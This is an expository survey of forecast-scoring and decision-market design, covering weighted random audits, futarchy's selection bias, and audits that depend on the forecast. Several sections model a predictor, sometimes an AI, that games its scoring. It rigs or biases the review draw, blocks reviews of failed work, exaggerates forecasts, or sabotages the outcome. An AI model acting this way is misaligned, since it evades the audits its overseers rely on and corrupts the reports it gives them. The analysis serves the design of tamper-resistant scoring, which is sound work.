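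Breaking the promise even part of the time can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the foundation announces that it will fund the less favoured project with probability 0.01 and weights the scores accordingly, but sometimes funds the favourite even when the draw picks the other project. A predictor who knows this discounts the weighted score for the less favoured project. If the foundation honours fewer than about half of these draws, the lie from the table again has a higher expected score than honesty. By the same reasoning, weighting works only if the principal knows its own probabilities. A committee that overrules the market whenever it feels strongly enough can't calculate the weights, because it doesn't know the probability to divide by.

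According to Chen and colleagues, the principal need not fix its decision rule in advance. It can look at the final forecasts, then give every option a nonzero chance of being chosen and weight the payments to match. Traders don't have to know the probabilities when they trade, as long as they believe that every option will have a chance and that the payments will be weighted accordingly. A public draw run by a third party would make that belief more reasonable, provided that nobody can tamper with the draw.

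*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that random choice with weighted scores does not ensure honest forecasts if the predictor has a stake of its own in the decision. Weighting removes the decision's effect on the expected score, but even with an honest draw, the predictor still gets its private benefit whenever the principal picks its preferred option. With projects A and B, the predictor can make B the favourite with the least loss of expected score by reporting about 0.375 for both, with B slightly ahead. The loss is 2 × 0.125², or about 0.031, which is $31 if one unit of score is worth $1,000. At e = 0.01, a predictor that would gain more than about $32 from B's funding does better by lying. Larger payments for accuracy raise that threshold, but they also increase the largest sum that either side might owe.

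The replication market run by Holzmeister and colleagues shows how a principal can make a promise to choose at random easier to believe. The researchers published their selection rule in advance, and repeating an experiment with a middling price did them no harm. Two of the 17 experiments priced between the top and bottom groups were selected at random, so each had a 2/17 chance. If an experiment was selected from these 17, a correct share in it paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens. A correct share paid one token in the top and bottom groups, where selection was certain. A correct share was therefore worth one token on average in every group, and a trader gained nothing by pushing an experiment from one group to another.

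Of the 12 experiments with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. Neither of the two chosen at random replicated. Prices had a correlation of 0.51 with the results, but average answers to an earlier survey that paid nothing for accuracy did almost as well, at 0.48. The market therefore shows that researchers can run a weighted design, but not that the weighting made anyone more honest. Testing that would require a similar market without weighting. The random choice was also fairly common and safe, so it tested the promise much less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of a harmful choice would have.

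### Paying for work that will probably not count

In the foundation's lottery, a 1% chance of review gave the predictor little reason to do research. Weighting restores the average reward, but this works only if the predictor will do research for a reward it will rarely receive.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses a similar problem among people paid to check an AI assistant's work. The employer plants occasional tasks in which the assistant's answer is wrong, and pays a bonus to workers who get them right. In the simplest version of the model, a worker's effort equals the chance of a planted task times the value the worker places on the bonus. If planted tasks become a hundred times rarer, the bonus must be worth a hundred times more to the worker to keep effort the same.

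If a bonus is paid a hundredth as often, a worker who cares only about average earnings needs it to be a hundred times larger, and the employer's average cost stays the same. But most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If a worker's satisfaction grows with the square root of the bonus, the bonus must be 10,000 times larger, which raises the employer's average cost a hundredfold. Large weights also give a cautious forecaster more reason to move its forecast away from what it believes, to avoid a rare but ruinous penalty.

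A market also ties up traders' money until it closes, so they can't use it for anything else. Suppose a trader has $100 and finds tickets selling for 50 cents that are worth 55. Buying 200 of them earns $10 on average in an ordinary market. If the market has only a 0.1% chance of counting, the same purchase earns one cent on average, so few people would bother to correct the price.

One proposal is to run 1,000 markets on different questions and announce that a random draw will void all but one of them. Since only one market will settle, the trader with $100 can buy $100 worth of tickets in every market and still lose no more than $100. If each market has a similar error to correct, the trader again expects to earn $10 in total. The principal also saves money, because it only has to fund the subsidy for the market that settles. If the questions are about the principal's own choices, it must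 make the choice in the drawn market at random, but it can use the other 999 prices as it likes.

dynomight suggests something similar for expensive medical and social experiments. A funder would collect proposals for a hundred trials, open a market on the result of each, and pay for a random 5% of them. Traders in those markets would be paid according to the results, and the rest would get their money back. The funder could then use the remaining prices to choose another 10% of the trials to run.

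Sharing money between markets solves the problem of idle capital, but it does not pay for more research. A trader who earns $10 must find errors in 1,000 markets, at one cent each. This suits a forecaster who can answer another question with almost no extra work, such as an AI system or a statistical model, but not a human expert who needs a day for each question. To make one question worth $10 of work, the principal would have to increase the surviving market's rewards 1,000-fold, which would cost about as much on average as 1,000 ordinary markets.

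### Securities with larger payouts

Most prediction market traders buy and sell tickets rather than submit forecasts for scoring. Chen and colleagues warned that weighted markets would need tickets with variable payouts or large upfront costs. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) works out a version with variable payouts. If the principal chooses an option that had probability q of being chosen, each winning ticket on that option pays 1/q dollars. A ticket on a project with a 10% chance of funding would pay $10 if the foundation funded the project and it succeeded. Unlike in Hanson's markets, buyers get no refund if the principal chooses something else. A trader who gives the project a 30% chance of success if funded still values the ticket at 0.1 × 0.3 × $10 = 30 cents.

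Wang and Pfeiffer prove that traders expect the same profit as under weighted scoring, but different people bear the risks. In one of their examples, a trader raises the forecast for the first option from 0.5 to 0.88 and lowers the forecast for the second from 0.5 to 0.27. If the principal then chooses the first option with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01, we can calculate the largest possible losses.

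| | Trader's largest loss | Principal's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | 62 | 38 |
| Tickets | 2 | 98 |

A trader who buys tickets can never lose more than the purchase price. But the principal no longer knows its largest possible loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of tickets on an option that later gets a small probability of being chosen.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could cover some of this risk. For a fee, an insurer would pay the principal a fixed sum if the draw picked a particular option, whatever that option's outcome. With enough of this insurance, the principal's possible losses return to what they were under weighted scoring, while traders still risk only what they spent. The insurer doesn't need to judge whether any project will succeed, because it is betting only on a draw with known probabilities. But it must have enough money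 to pay when the draw picks a one-in-a-hundred option, and it must trust the principal to run the draw fairly.

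## When does a conditional forecast show what an action would cause?

So far, an honest forecast has meant the predictor's true estimate of how likely an outcome is if a condition holds. A principal deciding whether to act instead needs to know how likely the outcome would be if someone imposed the action regardless of the circumstances. Statisticians write the first probability as P(Y | A) and the second as P(Y | do(A)), where A is the action and Y the outcome. The two can differ because people usually act for reasons, so the fact that they acted is evidence about the circumstances. A predictor can therefore report the first probability honestly and still lead the principal to the wrong choice.

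Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025). (Futarchy is Hanson's name for a system of government in which people vote on goals and decision markets choose the policies.) People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less. The 56% figure is useful for betting on a stranger's survival, but someone deciding whether to take a supplement should look at randomised trials, which suggest a small benefit at most.

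### Honest prices that mislead

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, shows how the same problem arises in a market where everyone is honest and well informed. In its example, the United States is about to elect either Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush, and voters want to know which choice carries the greater risk of a North Korean nuclear attack. Everyone agrees that the world is in one of seven equally likely states.

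| | States in which Clinton wins | States in which Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-Un stays in power and attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Kim stays in power and does not attack | 1 | 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim, and there is no attack | 1 | 2 |

In this example, the winner by assumption has no effect on whether an attack happens. Imposing either president on all seven states would leave an attack in two of them, so the causal chance is 2/7 for both. But an attack follows in one of the three states Clinton wins and one of the four Bush wins, so the conditional forecasts are 1/3 and 1/4. Bush looks safer only because Clinton is more likely to win in the states where Kim survives.

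A principal who knows about this common cause can correct for it by running separate markets for the case where Kim stays and the case where he falls. Whoever wins, the chance of an attack is 1/2 if Kim stays and zero if he falls. Kim has a 4/7 chance of staying, so the overall chance of an attack is 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7. But every further yes-or-no factor doubles the number of markets. Ten factors would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and traders would have to agree on what the factors were.

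The common cause may also be something only the decision-maker knows. In one dynomight example, a billionaire has bought a company, and rumour has it that he hates the chief executive and wants to ruin the firm out of spite. Dismissing a bad chief executive would help the company, but it would also confirm the rumour, so traders expect a lower share price if it happens. Asking about the share price two years after a dismissal rules out the possibility that a falling price caused the dismissal, but the billionaire's motives would still affect the forecast.

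### Bolton Bailey's coin market

One possible fix is to let the market make the decision, so that nobody's hidden motives can affect it. Dynomight's essay responds to this idea with a thought experiment about two coins, which Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned into a real market in 2025.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A ticket on either coin pays $1 if the organiser flips that coin and it lands heads. The organiser reveals which way B always lands 24 hours before trading closes, then flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other.

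A is the better coin for anyone who has to choose before the reveal. But traders quickly pushed B to about 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* in the site's newsletter.

They had good reason to. Suppose a trader buys a B ticket at price x before the reveal, and assume that the organiser will certainly flip B if it is the always-heads coin. Let v be the chance that the organiser voids the B market if B is the always-tails coin. The trader receives $1 with probability 0.59, gets x back with probability 0.41v, and otherwise loses the stake. The trader breaks even when

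x = 0.59 + 0.41vx,

which gives

**x = 0.59/(1 − 0.41v).**

| Chance of a refund if B always lands tails (v) | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.59 |
| 4.1% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A 4.1% chance of a refund is enough to bring B level with A. A price of 90 cents implies a v of about 84%, though traders may have thought a refund was more likely than that and held back for other reasons, such as not wanting to tie up their money.

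Ninety cents is also the honest conditional forecast. If v is 84%, B lands heads 90% of the times the organiser flips it. Traders would be misled only if they read the price as the chance that B would land heads if flipped today. They would then choose B over A and lower their chance of heads by one percentage point. The loss could be much larger, because with the same v, a trick coin with a 20% chance of being always-heads would trade at 61 cents, still above A.

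The market's choice after the reveal was sound. The organiser flips B if it is the always-heads coin and A otherwise, so the overall chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, which is higher than if the organiser had committed to either coin in advance.

The experiment confirmed that traders would bid up the worse coin before the reveal. But B turned out to be the always-heads coin, so nobody saw the other half of the prediction, in which B's price crashes and buyers get their money back. A single result of heads also can't show whether 0.59 or 0.90 was the better forecast.

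### Price, then information, then decision

Hanson accepts the arithmetic, and his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, had already listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems with these markets. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he replies that the bias arises only when traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone uses that information to decide. Bailey's market follows this order. Once B's nature is public and only the decision remains, the winning price is correct.

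Dynomight devised a second game to show that the bias can last until the moment of decision. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1 the market closes at once, on a 2 the organiser reveals B's nature, and on any other number nothing happens. The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so v is one half and B trades at 74 cents. If the close comes first, the organiser flips B even though it is the worse coin, so the bias affects the actual choice. It could also lead to a much worse choice. A short calculation shows that a trick coin with a 43% chance of being always-heads would still trade just above A's 60 cents.

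Hanson agrees that taking these prices at face value would be a mistake, and proposes splitting the choice into daily decisions. Each day's market would offer coin A, coin B and waiting. Since nothing can be revealed between the day's final price and the day's choice, B is worth 59 cents and A 60, so the worse coin no longer ranks above the better one. Waiting is worth about 72 cents, because half the time the reveal comes before the eventual choice and allows a better one.

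His other remedies also aim to close the gap between what traders know and what the decision-maker knows. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends letting the market decide directly, or letting insiders trade so that prices include their information. It also recommends that the decision-maker announce the decision just beforehand, measure prices over a short, known period, and pay more for information just before that period begins. These measures suit a vote with a fixed date better than a board decision, since a board often decides to act because it has just learned something.

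Hanson also argues that the bias seldom reverses the advice. To see how a reversal can happen, suppose a board knows which of two situations its company is in, while traders think the two are equally likely.

| | Share price if the board dismisses the chief executive | Share price if it keeps the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| First situation | $60 | $40 |
| Second situation | $95 | $100 |

The board acts in the shareholders' interest, so it dismisses the chief executive only in the first situation. Traders therefore forecast $60 after a dismissal and $100 otherwise. These forecasts make keeping the chief executive look much better, although someone who knew no more than the traders would do better to choose dismissal, which averages $77.50 against $70. Hanson draws a similar case as an oval of possible share prices and finds that the forecasts favor the worse choice for only a few of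 the oval shapes he drew. How often this happens in practice depends on how much real boards know that traders do not, and he offers no data on that.

The Manifold newsletter sides with Hanson, comparing the problem to gerrymandering, which is a reason to draw electoral districts carefully but not to abandon elections. It argues that the coin market needed three artificial features: exact odds, a scheduled reveal before the close, and resolution by the market's own prices. But only the reveal is essential. A trader can use the break-even formula with a rough guess in place of 59%, and even a chance that information will arrive raises v above zero. The newsletter also reports a later contest in which Manifold users chose their rock-paper-scissors moves by decision market and beat a single opponent 4–3. A team choosing moves at random would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter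 says the result probably doesn't mean much.

One reader of Dynomight's essay objected that traders can safely overpay for an option only while it is unlikely to be chosen on its current merits. In a market on whether amputating a patient's leg would cure a cancer, for example, there might be a 1% chance that a scan will show amputation to be the right treatment. If surgeons will certainly wait for the scan, a ticket conditional on amputation is worth nearly $1. If there is a 10% chance that they would operate despite a bad scan, the ticket is worth only about 9 cents. So buyers will sell once their own bids might cause the amputation. This limits the bias but does not remove it, since the 74-cent price in the daily game already allows for the chance that the organiser flips B without a reveal.

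Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix a market that always cancels its bets when the final price falls below some threshold. Traders who disagree only about cases in which the market cancels the bets will pay the same for a ticket, even if one of them thinks the coin is more likely to land heads overall. This is similar to the earlier example of two predictors who disagree only about a project that nobody will fund. Dynomight believes the theorem is new.

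### Can a market create its own bias?

Some critics of futarchy further argue that letting the market decide does not solve the problem even when no outside information arrives, because traders' beliefs about one another can create the correlation. Suppose a foundation's work will be worth 100 in good economic times and 50 in bad, and the two are equally likely. The foundation is considering building a lavish headquarters, which would reduce the value by 5 in either case. Traders believe that the market will approve the building with probability 0.8 in good times and 0.2 in bad.

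Approval is then a sign of good times, so traders value the foundation's work at 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 45 = 85 if the market approves the building and at 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 if the market rejects it. The value is 25 points higher with approval, even though the building lowers it by 5 points in both good times and bad. On this view futarchy is parasitic on the organisation it governs, since traders profit by betting on the economy while the organisation pays for the building. The same reasoning could make the market reject a useful rescue package, because passing it would look like a sign of crisis.

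The example assumes that approval is linked to good times, but that link is hard to sustain. If the prices were always 85 and 60, the market would approve the building in bad times too, and approval would no longer indicate good times. The value given approval would fall to 70, its true level. The price given rejection could stay at 60, however, because the organiser would refund every bet on rejection and nobody would profit from correcting it to 75. A trader with enough money could break this pattern by buying rejection tickets until rejection won, unless other traders took the purchase as a sign of bad news and sold. So the criticism is strongest when each trader holds a little private information and cannot tell what moved the price. Nobody has measured the size of the effect in a working decision market.

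### What an independent trigger restores

A more general form of the coin formula shows what a random trigger changes. Let h be the chance that bets on B count if B is the always-heads coin, and t the chance that they count if it is the always-tails coin. The break-even price is

**0.59h/(0.59h + 0.41t).**

In Bailey's market, h was close to 1 and t was 0.16, based on the 84% estimate, which gives a price of 90 cents. If h equals t, they cancel and the price is 59 cents, however small they are. The price of a bet that counts one time in a thousand can therefore show the causal chance, as long as the bet is equally likely to count whichever kind of coin B is.

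Choosing at random some of the time does not achieve this by itself. Suppose the organiser tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B in 5% of cases, follows the prices in the other 95%, and counts the bets on the chosen coin every time. If following the prices always means choosing B when it is always-heads and A when B is always-tails, then h is 0.975, t is 0.025 and the price is 98 cents, so the critics are right that this much randomness hardly helps. If bets count only in the random 5%, as in the scheme with the 20-sided die, h and t are both 0.025 and the price returns to 59 cents. Dividing each bet's weight by the probability of the choice also works, because it gives each kind of coin the same total weight.

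For a conditional forecast to show what an action would cause, both the trigger and the choice of action once it occurs must be independent of every fact that bears on the outcome and that the predictor does not already know. The action must also work the same way when imposed at random as in ordinary use. Hanson once suggested a market on presidential candidates that counts only if the vote is nearly tied, when the winner is close to random. But as dynomight points out, a narrow result may itself cause riots or tempt foreign adversaries, so the forecast might not apply to a president who wins comfortably.

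*No Futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* defends decision markets by proposing a version of the die scheme in which an independent trigger makes bets count only 0.1% of the time. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, while causal decision theory ranks them by their effects. A trader who cares only about the bet has no reason to account for how the principal uses the prices in the other 99.9% of cases, because those cases never affect the payout. Critics argue that traders would account for this, and so would go back to pricing actions by what taking them would reveal instead of by their effects.

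The critics' case is stronger when a trader has a stake in the decision. Suppose bets count in only 1% of cases, when a coin toss decides between two contractors, and otherwise the principal hires the contractor with the higher market price 80% of the time. A bad contractor that would earn $1 million from the job gains an expected $792,000 by keeping its own price higher. Its bets count against it only 0.5% of the time, so it could lose about $158 million on those occasions and still break even on average. Traders who took the other side would expect to win whatever the contractor expected to lose, but they would need comparable sums to stake. An independent trigger therefore removes the selection bias, but the price may still depend on which traders can afford to move it.

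The same post claims that ordinary markets already contain some of the necessary randomness, because people sometimes ignore prices. If Apple's chief executive hired a terrible designer, the share price would fall only to the extent that traders doubted he would notice the fall and reverse the decision. This supports a causal reading of prices only if people ignore them at random. If a board overrules the market because it has other information, the bias returns.

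One partial remedy, which Hanson suggests, is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that a market would have accepted. This does less harm than adopting bad ones at random. But the bets on rejection show what rejection would cause only if they count solely for those random rejections. If the market would accept half of all proposals, random rejections make up less than 5% of all rejections, so a price based on all rejections will mostly reflect the ordinary ones.

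Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026) proposes a second layer of markets that forecast what the conditional prices will be on the eve of a decision. In his example, there is a 25% chance of striking oil, which would raise growth and help the Republicans win. Democratic policies would add three percentage points more to growth than Republican ones whether or not oil is found, but the ordinary conditional prices show a gap of only 1.4 points. Bets on the election-eve prices pay out whoever wins, so they average over both oil scenarios correctly and recover the full three points. Alexander concedes that the method misses anything that influences voters before traders know about it.

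It also needs meaningful prices for the losing option. In the coin market, once everyone knows that B always lands tails, any price for B below A's 60 cents leads to a refund, so traders don't have to push it to zero. A forecast of B's closing price could then be anywhere from 59 to nearly 84 cents. Manifold users created derivative markets on the two coins, and the gap in the main market remained. This isn't evidence against Alexander's idea, because he proposes reading the derivative markets' prices instead of the main market's.

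### When reviewers choose what to check

An AI system faces the same selection when people decide which of its forecasts to check. In one of dynomight's examples, an assistant forwards a banned commenter's appeal to the blogger only if it has at least an 80% chance of success, and bets count only on appeals that the blogger reads. Suppose operators score an AI system's forecasts the same way. Unless the system can see something the assistant missed, its honest forecast for "reinstated if read" will be at least 0.8 even for an appeal that looks hopeless, because the assistant would forward that appeal only after finding some merit in it. Anyone who used these forecasts in place of the assistant's screening would reinstate far too many people.

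Reviewers who look for trouble create the opposite error. Suppose a company asks an AI system how likely each of 1,000 software changes is to contain a serious bug, and 100 of them do. Engineers inspect the changes that look odd to them, which include 40 of the buggy ones and 18 of the sound ones, and the company scores the AI only on those 58. If the AI cannot see what made a change look odd, the forecast with the best expected score is 69% (40/58) for every change. That forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.21 on the inspected changes, while a forecast of 10%, the true rate across all the changes, would score −0.56. Training on these scores would push the AI away from the accurate forecasts the company needs for the changes that nobody inspects.

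The company could give the AI everything its engineers use to choose which changes to inspect, much as Hanson advises letting insiders trade. If the AI knows all their reasons, it learns nothing more from the fact that they inspected a change. But hunches are hard to write down. Weighting the scores would require knowing how likely the engineers were to inspect each change given what they noticed about it, and it could not correct for kinds of changes they never inspect.

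A lottery avoids both difficulties but finds fewer bugs. If the company inspected 58 changes at random, it would expect to find about six buggy ones, compared with the engineers' 40. It can use both methods, relying on the engineers' choices to find bugs and the lottery to score the AI. The lottery must then include all 1,000 changes, and the company must score every change it draws, including those the engineers would have picked. Leaving those out would make the scored changes look safer than the rest.

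## When does a predictor gain by changing its chance of being scored?

The software company's lottery works because nothing the AI reports or does can affect which changes the company draws. But auditors with small budgets may prefer to check forecasts near 50%, where a review is more informative, and rarely check confident ones. The predictor can then raise or lower the trigger probability q by changing its forecast.

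### Audits that depend on the forecast

Suppose the foundation reviews 10% of the projects with forecasts from 0.4 to 0.6 and 1% of the others. The predictor receives the negative Brier score on each reviewed project and zero on the rest. If it gives a project a 0.5 chance of success, it expects 0.1 × −0.25 = −0.025 from an honest report. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score on review falls to −0.41, but a review is ten times less likely, so it expects 0.01 × −0.41, or about −0.004. Reporting 0.61 would do even better, at about −0.0026, because 0.61 is also outside the heavily reviewed range but is much closer to the predictor's actual estimate.

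Adding 1 to every score reverses the incentive, as it did when the foundation reviewed only the projects it funded. The predictor that believes the probability is 0.5 now gains by staying in the audited range, and one that believes it is 0.9 gains by entering it.

| Belief | Report | Brier score | Brier score plus 1 | Brier score divided by q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (honest) | −0.025 | 0.075 | −0.25 |
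| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.004 | 0.006 | −0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 (honest) | −0.001 | 0.009 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.018 | 0.082 | −0.18 |

Whether a predictor avoids or seeks reviews therefore depends on the sign of its expected score. Dividing each score by the true q for that report, as in the last column, makes honesty optimal again.

People on forecasting websites control q more directly, because they choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) analyse how this affects their incentives in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. If a site ranks people by their average Brier penalty, someone who averages 0.09 should skip every question with a true chance between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she knows that chance exactly. Any forecast between 0.3 and 0.7 would worsen her average whatever the outcome, because the penalty would always be above 0.09.

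A site that adds up each person's scores relative to the crowd creates the opposite incentive. Suppose two people forecast 0.2 and 0.6, and a third copies their average of 0.4. The copier's penalty is 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't, while the other two have average penalties of 0.40 and 0.20. The copier beats their average by 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the question, whereas a blank answer scores zero. One author, then a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that copying the crowd there could take a newcomer into the top 100 within a few months.

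An auditor could also look for false forecasts instead of uncertain ones. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models an audit that is more likely to catch a forecaster the further the report is from the truth. If a forecast can influence the outcome, adding such an audit to a strictly proper score reduces lying but doesn't end it. Suppose a published forecast pulls the true chance halfway towards itself, and the expected audit penalty equals the square of the misreport. By Chan's formula, a predictor that starts from 0.7 does best by reporting 0.8, or 0.71 if the penalty is ten times larger.

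Chan's solution is to pay the predictor a flat fee and rely on the audit penalty as the only incentive. The predictor then has nothing to gain from the outcome and does best by reporting honestly to avoid the penalty. But the auditor must be able to tell a false probability from a true one. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the truth, and that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

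### When the announced probability is wrong

Suppose the foundation returns to a simple lottery, announces a 1% chance of review for every project, and multiplies each score by 100. The predictor can't change q through its report, but it has found a way to tamper with the draw. If it changes the real chance of review to a, it expects

(a/0.01) × [−(p − r)² − p(1 − p)].

For any a above zero, the best report is still r = p. The predictor therefore has no reason to lie about the project, but it has a reason to change a. The table below shows what an honest predictor expects when p = 0.7.

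| Real chance of review | Brier score × 100 | (Brier score + 1) × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.021 | 0.079 |
| 1% (as announced) | −0.21 | 0.79 |
| 2% | −0.42 | 1.58 |
| 10% | −2.10 | 7.90 |

Weighting can't remove this incentive, because the foundation divides the score by the probability of review it announced, and the predictor has changed the actual probability. Weighting also makes tampering more rewarding. If one unit of score is worth $1,000, cutting the chance of review from 1% to 0.1% saves the predictor $1.89 without weighting and $189 with it.

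The foundation could look for tampering by counting reviews. Across 10,000 forecasts it should see about 100, give or take 10, so 50 would be strong evidence that something was wrong. But across 100 forecasts, a fair draw produces no reviews 37% of the time. Counting also wouldn't detect a predictor that changes which project is reviewed. If a project with a 0.95 chance of success is reviewed instead of one with a 0.5 chance, the number of reviews stays the same, but the predictor's expected Brier score on that review improves from −0.25 to about −0.05.

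### Protecting the draw

The most direct defence is to prevent the predictor from influencing the draw that decides whether it is scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same whatever the agent does. They illustrate the idea with a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. Staff check the ID of 1% of attendees at random, correct any mistakes, and deduct one point from the robot for each. The robot also earns a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one.

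In the model, two-thirds of the attendees who look under 18 really are. Giving one of them a wristband adds 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.007 points, to the robot's expected penalties and makes the robot almost certain to earn a point for a drink. The robot therefore gives wristbands to everyone. It can't influence the random check, but most of its reward depends on the wristband, which it controls.

Armstrong and O'Rourke would remedy this by basing the drinks reward on the random check too. Among people whose IDs the staff checked, the robot gains a point for each adult it served and loses one for each minor. It then does best by giving wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But the proof depends on the robot using a correct model of its world. If the designers overlook a way for it to influence the staff's choice of whom to check, the robot can rig the event they called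 unriggable.

A predictor that has access to the draw's result before it reports can answer honestly on the 1% of projects that the foundation will review, report anything about the rest, and still have a record that looks excellent. The draw should therefore come after the report, or at least stay secret until then.

The draw for review should also come before anyone learns how the project turned out. Suppose the foundation adds 0.25 to each Brier score, and the predictor can block the review of any project that it knows has failed. If the predictor believes the chance of success is 0.7 and reports 0.7, it scores 0.16 on a success, for an average of 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.112 before allowing for the chance of review. If it reports 1, it scores 0.25 on a success, for an average of 0.175. The predictor gains by exaggerating because it can escape the penalty for failure, so this kind of tampering distorts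 the forecast as well as the draw.

A principal can prove that it fixed a draw in advance by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the result that others can check later. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a player who did this when he faced Manifold's users at rock-paper-scissors. He locked in each move before opening the markets and posted its hash. With only three possible words, anyone can find the move by hashing each one and comparing, unless the player adds random text before computing the hash. A hash also can't show that the principal carried out the reviews it drew.

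### Scores centred on zero

A principal who can't fully protect the draw can try to make the predictor indifferent to it. One method is to subtract the Brier score of a reference forecast b, such as the usual success rate, from the predictor's own score. If the foundation reviews the project, the predictor expects

(p − b)² − (p − r)².

An honest predictor expects a score of (p − b)² if it is reviewed, which is zero if it agrees with the reference forecast and positive otherwise. With b = 0.5, a predictor that believes 0.5 expects to gain nothing from a review, but one that believes 0.9 expects to gain 0.16. In the audit that checks middling forecasts more often, the second predictor would still report 0.6, since its expected score is 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0016 for reporting 0.9.

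No other strictly proper score can solve this for every belief. By a standard theorem that Chen and colleagues restate, an honest predictor's expected score must be a strictly convex function of its belief, meaning its graph always curves upwards. For a yes-or-no outcome, such a curve can equal zero for at most two beliefs.

A second predictor can provide a better reference. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that zero-sum competition between predictors removes their incentive to influence which action the principal takes. If two predictors share the same belief and report it, the difference between their scores is zero, whatever q is. If one believes 0.7 and the other 0.6, each expects to gain 0.01 from a review. Both would then benefit from more reviews, but by much less than the 0.21 the first predictor could expect to save by avoiding a review under an ordinary Brier score. The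 method gives less protection if one predictor knows far more than the other.

### When the predictor has a stake in the decision

Even a perfect draw doesn't remove the incentive to misreport if the predictor benefits from the decision itself. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks the local weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor chooses the hall. Everyone will see whether it rains, so the forecaster can't avoid being scored, but she may still want to exaggerate the chance of rain.

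Suppose the mayor books the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.4. The forecaster believes the chance is 0.3, but the hall's owner will pay her $100 if the hall is booked. If the mayor pays her by Brier score, at $1,000 per unit, reporting 0.4 lowers her expected pay by $10 but earns her the owner's $100. Boutilier's compensation rule subtracts the forecaster's private benefit from her pay. The mayor therefore deducts $100 whenever the hall is booked, so reporting 0.4 leaves the forecaster $10 worse off on average.

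The rule also works when the mayor checks only 1% of forecasts, as long as she makes the deduction every time she books the hall. If she made it only on the forecasts she checked, the deduction would have to be $10,000. The forecaster doesn't need to know the 0.4 threshold in advance, only that the mayor will deduct the benefit from whichever venue she chooses. Hiding the threshold without making the deduction would reduce the incentive to lie but not remove it.

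Boutilier notes that an expert may refuse to take part on these terms. If the forecaster thinks the mayor will book the hall without any advice, she can keep quiet and collect her $100. To guarantee her cooperation whatever she expects, the mayor must pay her enough to match the outcome she likes best. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the principal's.

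The mayor may also misjudge the benefit. Boutilier proves that if the mayor knows the forecaster's benefit from each venue to within a range of $20, and estimates both in the same way (by taking the midpoint, say), the forecaster can gain at most $20 by lying. Since a lie costs the forecaster $1,000 times the square of its size, she will not move her forecast by more than about 0.14. The mayor can then choose the wrong venue only when the forecaster's belief is fairly close to the threshold, and she loses little there because she is nearly indifferent between the venues. If the mayor checked 1% of forecasts without weighting the scores, even the largest possible lie would cost the forecaster only $10, which the gain from a $20 error could exceed.

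### When the predictor can act on the project

A predictor may also be able to change whether the project succeeds. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that a market on terrorist attacks could reward terrorism and that a company's internal market on a product launch could reward sabotage. They call a payment method "principal-aligned" if it gives predictors no incentive to take actions that harm the principal.

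The Brier score fails this test. An honest predictor who gives a project a 0.3 chance of success expects −0.21. If it makes failure certain and forecasts zero, it gets 0. The foundation can remove this incentive by adding 1 to the score whenever the project succeeds. The bonus doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still optimal, and the honest predictor expects

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected payment rises with the project's chance of success, so sabotage now lowers it from 0.09 to 0. But the bonus gives the predictor a new reason to tamper with the lottery. When the chance of success is 0.7, the predictor expects 0.49 from a correctly weighted lottery, and it could double that by secretly doubling the chance of review. The foundation could subtract 0.49 from every score before weighting it, but this would make the predictor indifferent to the chance of review only for projects with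 a 0.7 chance of success.

Shi and colleagues prove that with n predictors, a principal-aligned method can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one. An ordinary market pays each trader only for improving the previous forecast, so its total cost doesn't grow with the number of traders. But a trader who lowers the forecast from 0.9 to 0.6 scores 0.45 if the project fails and −0.15 if it succeeds. To remove the motive for sabotage, the foundation would have to pay that trader a success bonus of at least 0.6, and it might owe other traders similar bonuses.

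### Markets that traders can void

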